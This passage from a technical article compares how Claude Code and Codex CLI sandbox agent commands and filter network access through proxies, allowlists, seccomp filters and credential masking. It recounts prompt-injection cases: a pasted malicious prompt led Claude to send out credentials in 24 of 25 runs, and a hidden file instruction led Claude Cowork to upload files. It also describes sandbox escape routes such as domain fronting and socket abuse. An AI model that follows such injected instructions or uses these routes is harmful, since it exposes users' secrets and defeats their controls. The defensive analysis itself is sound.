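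Administrators can disallow that mode. OpenAI published a configuration from its own use of Codex that allows only `read-only` and `workspace-write`. It also makes `~/development` a writable root, which is convenient for people who work on several projects, but means that a command Codex runs for one project can damage the others in that directory.

### When the sandbox can't start

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs the packages Bubblewrap and socat (which passes data between network connections and sockets). If either is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, according to the May documentation. Someone who overlooks the warning may wrongly believe that their commands are sandboxed. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code stop with an error instead. Anthropic intends this setting for organisations that require sandboxing,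 but it makes sense for anyone who relies on the sandbox.

Codex first looks for an installed `bwrap`. It ignores any copy in the current working directory, because a malicious project could supply a fake `bwrap` that runs commands without restrictions. If Codex finds no installed copy, it shows a warning and uses its built-in copy.

Codex's built-in copy of `bwrap` also needs user namespaces, so it doesn't help if the system blocks them. Codex warns about this at startup, and sandboxed commands then fail instead of running unprotected. WSL1, the first version of Windows' system for running Linux programs, doesn't have user namespaces, so Codex refuses sandboxed commands there before calling `bwrap`. Claude Code can't use its sandbox on WSL1 either, but Anthropic gives users the choice of upgrading to WSL2 or working without a sandbox.

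Refusing to run is safer, but a user whose commands all fail may be tempted to switch to `danger-full-access`. If the user's rules are simple enough, the older Landlock sandbox is a better alternative because it doesn't need user namespaces.

Anthropic and OpenAI also give different advice for handling Ubuntu 24.04's restriction on user namespaces. Anthropic tells users to add the simple AppArmor profile that exempts `bwrap`. OpenAI recommends the stricter optional profile, which is the better choice, and suggests turning off the restriction for the whole machine only if the profile doesn't work.

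Containers can cause similar problems. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting lets it run inside Docker without extra privileges. Anthropic warns that this setting weakens security considerably and should be used only where something else, such as the container itself, provides the isolation. Codex's sandbox program has a narrower option, `--no-proc`, for containers that don't allow it to mount a new `/proc`.

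## How Claude Code and Codex CLI limit network access

Bubblewrap can only share the host's network with a command or cut the command off from it. To let a command reach some websites but not others, Claude Code and Codex both cut it off and let it connect only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.

### A package download in Claude Code

Suppose Claude runs `npm install`, which downloads JavaScript packages from `registry.npmjs.org`. On Linux, with the sandbox on, the request takes this route:

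1. Claude Code sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which give programs the address of a proxy. npm reads them and connects to a port on `localhost`, which here means the sandbox itself.
2. The relay program socat receives the data on that port and passes it through a Unix domain socket.
3. Claude Code's proxy, outside the sandbox, compares the hostname with the user's lists of allowed and denied domains.
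4. If the user has allowed the host, the proxy looks up its address, connects to it and passes data in both directions.

The Unix domain socket can cross the boundary because it has a file path. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this socket as the sandbox's only access to the internet.

Programs can't bypass the restrictions by ignoring the environment variables, because direct connections fail with an error such as "Network is unreachable". This also means that most database drivers and plain `ssh` can't connect even to an allowed host, and `ping` doesn't work at all. Claude Code makes an exception for Git by sending its SSH connections through the proxy. For other tools, Anthropic suggests running the command outside the sandbox, where it has no file or network limits.

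The proxy also blocks hostnames that resolve only to local addresses, such as those of the user's own machine and 169.254.169.254, where cloud servers can often obtain credentials. Without this check, whoever controls an allowed domain could point it at a private service on the user's machine. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed hostname resolved to.

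### Hosts outside Claude Code's allowlist

The allowlist starts empty, so Claude Code normally prompts the user to allow `registry.npmjs.org` on the first `npm install`. The command waits in the sandbox for the answer. "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" allows it in later sessions too.

Other permission modes handle unlisted hosts differently. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and an approval covers only that command. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code lets commands reach unlisted hosts without asking, so the allowlist has little effect. Setting `strictAllowlist` to `true` makes the proxy block unlisted hosts in every mode, which is better for unattended runs. Hosts on the `deniedDomains` list stay blocked in every mode.

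When a user saves an approval for a domain, Claude Code stores it as a rule for WebFetch, its built-in tool for reading web pages. It applies WebFetch rules to sandboxed commands too, so a user who lets WebFetch read a site also lets those commands send data there. The sandbox's own `allowedDomains` setting doesn't restrict WebFetch, which runs outside the sandbox.

### The same download in Codex

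Codex turns the network off by default, so `npm install` can't download anything inside the sandbox, and Codex has to ask for approval to run it with network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the setting that opens the network:

```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true
```

On its own, this setting lets commands connect to any destination. To limit them to npm's registry, the user also has to turn on the proxy:

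```
[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "registry.npmjs.org" = "allow" }
```

The two settings combine as follows:

| `network_access` | `network_proxy` | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | Nothing |
| On | Off | Any destination |
| On | On | Only destinations that the domain rules allow |

Codex's default is stricter than Claude Code's, but its settings are easier to get wrong. A user who wants to allow one website but forgets the second setting allows every website. The newer permission profiles, which were in beta in July 2026, have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, turning on the network in a profile gives full access by default, and most profiles should add domain rules.

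When both settings are on, the request follows much the same route as in Claude Code, with OpenAI's own code in place of socat. OpenAI added this code in February 2026, and OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge* shows the steps:

1. Before it starts `bwrap`, Codex's sandbox program reads the proxy's address from the environment variables. It creates a Unix domain socket in a directory that only the user can open, and starts a bridge, a small process that forwards data from the socket to the proxy.
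2. `bwrap` builds the sandbox with `--unshare-net`, and the sandbox program runs again inside it.
3. There it starts a second bridge, which listens on a free local port, and changes the proxy variables to point to that port.
4. npm connects to the port. The inner bridge passes the request to the socket, the outer bridge passes it to the proxy, and the proxy checks the domain.

The traffic therefore goes from TCP, the usual protocol for internet connections, to a Unix domain socket and back to TCP. If the sandbox program can't find a usable proxy address, it stops with an error instead of running the command with unrestricted network access. Before this change, proxy mode gave commands no network access. The bridge works only with Bubblewrap, so users who fall back on the older Landlock sandbox can't use it.

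Codex's proxy blocks more local destinations than Claude Code's. By default, it refuses connections to private addresses, such as those of a company's internal servers, even if the hostname is on the allowlist, whereas Claude Code connects to internal servers that are on its allowlist. OpenAI acknowledges that Codex's check can't fully prevent DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a hostname after the check. Preventing it would require Codex to connect to the same address it had checked.

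Codex can search the web without giving the commands it runs network access. By default, its search tool uses an index of web pages maintained by OpenAI instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the agent with a prompt injection, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

### Why the filters block new Unix domain sockets

Both agents let commands read most of the disk, so commands may be able to reach sockets other than the proxy's, such as those for Docker and D-Bus, and use them to act outside the sandbox. A seccomp filter can prevent this by blocking the system calls that a program needs to use a new socket.

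In the February 2026 code, Codex has a different filter for each network mode:

| Mode | Internet sockets | Unix domain sockets |
|---|---|---|
| Network off | The command can't create them | The command can create them, but can't use `connect` to reach another program |
| Proxy | The command can create them, but they lead only to the sandbox's own local ports | The command can't create them |

According to a comment in the code, a new Unix domain socket could let the command bypass the bridge in proxy mode. The bridge needs such sockets, so Codex starts it before loading the filter. Both filters also block io_uring, a kernel interface through which a program could otherwise perform network operations without making the blocked calls.

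Blocking every new Unix domain socket can break programs that use pairs of these sockets to communicate with their own child processes. In network-off mode, OpenAI allowed this use so that tools such as `cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code, could run. The proxy-mode filter blocks such pairs, so these tools may fail in that mode.

In Claude Code, the filter is optional. If it is missing, the sandbox still starts and the proxy still checks domains, but sandboxed commands can use any Unix domain socket they can reach. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command on WSL2 can also start Windows programs through a socket, and only the filter blocks this.

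Users can check for the filter in the `/sandbox` panel and install it with `npm install -g @anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime`. Anyone who relies on the sandbox for security should install it, though the sandbox can then block the socket of ssh-agent, a program that holds a user's SSH keys. If that happens, Git has to read the key from a file, which fails if the user has hidden `~/.ssh` from sandboxed commands.

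### Why file and network limits need each other

If a command can read private files and connect to any server, it can send the files out. If it can't use the network but can write anywhere, it can change a shell start-up file or the agent's settings so that code later runs outside the sandbox with network access.

Claude Code has a setting, `filesystem.disabled`, that removes the file limits and keeps the network limits. Anthropic offers it to users who only want to control where commands connect, and warns that a command could use its wider file access to escape the network limits. A project's own settings can't turn it on, so cloning a malicious repository isn't enough to remove the file limits this way.

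These limits matter because a malicious prompt can make an agent send credentials to an outside server. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting such a prompt into Claude Code. Anthropic reports that Claude sent out credentials from the machine in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

The 24 runs show that a model can follow malicious instructions very reliably when they seem to come from its user. The 96% rate doesn't apply to malicious prompts in general, because Anthropic repeated a single prompt that had already worked. Anthropic's defences in the model check for actions that the user didn't ask for, but here the user appeared to have asked. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would work: blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of reach.

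That conclusion is convincing, but Claude Code's default sandbox settings would provide only part of this protection. Sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the user blocks them. Connecting to an unlisted server would normally trigger an approval prompt, but the employee answering it would be the one who had just trusted the malicious instructions. Setting `strictAllowlist` removes that decision. A permission rule that denies Read access to the credentials helps even if the attacker's server is on the allowlist, because it covers both sandboxed commands and Claude's built-in Read tool. A `denyRead` entry doesn't stop the Read tool. Codex blocks network access by default, which would stop a sandboxed command from sending the data unless the user approved running it with more access. With `network_access` on and the proxy off, Codex's sandbox wouldn't stop the command from sending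 the data.

### What an allowed domain lets a command do

An allowlist controls which hosts a command can contact, but not what it does there. If a user allows `github.com` so that Claude can download source code, a command could also upload private files to an attacker's repository. Anthropic warns against allowing domains this broad, and OpenAI notes that its domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

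The problem has occurred in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, which uses a virtual machine instead of Bubblewrap. Instructions hidden in a malicious file led Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's API, which the allowlist had to permit. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes on only those API requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning that allowing a domain also allows every function that a program can reach through it.

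Anthropic also observed that the virtual machine had worked as intended, while the proxy Anthropic had written itself had failed. Claude Code and Codex similarly combine established components, such as Bubblewrap and seccomp, with newer proxies written by their own developers. The proxies therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the sandbox.

By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it couldn't apply a fix like Cowork's. It can read the hostname a program gives, but not the encrypted request. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one, a technique called domain fronting. Users who need stronger control can supply their own proxy that decrypts and inspects requests. Claude Code then stops applying its allowlist to traffic that goes through the user's proxy, so that proxy has to do all the filtering.

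Narrow rules reduce the risk without any of this extra work. In both agents, `*.example.com` covers every subdomain of `example.com`, while a rule for an exact host covers only that host. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) allows a Microsoft login site and `*.openai.com`, blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. But `*.openai.com` also covers OpenAI's API, which could create a risk like the one in Cowork, depending on what the API accepts and whether something checks whose account a request uses.

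### Secrets in environment variables

By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit environment variables, including any that hold API keys or access tokens. Any command can read these credentials and send them to any host that the proxy allows, and hiding files doesn't prevent this.

A user can list an environment variable in the `sandbox.credentials` setting with the mode `deny`, and Claude Code then removes it before each sandboxed command runs. The setting has no built-in list of secrets, so sandboxed commands can still read any variable the user forgets to list. It also applies only to sandboxed commands. Setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` makes Claude Code strip credentials from every process it starts.

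Removing a token also breaks commands that need it. Claude Code's `mask` mode avoids this by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token in requests to allowed hosts. Users can limit which hosts receive each token. Otherwise, the proxy inserts it in requests to any host in `allowedDomains`, which is risky if the list is long.

Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, which the experimental setting `network.tlsTerminate` enables. Without that setting, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the token stays secret. Masking stops a command from learning the token but not from using it. For example, if a masked GitHub token has permission to delete a repository, a malicious command can still send the request to delete it.
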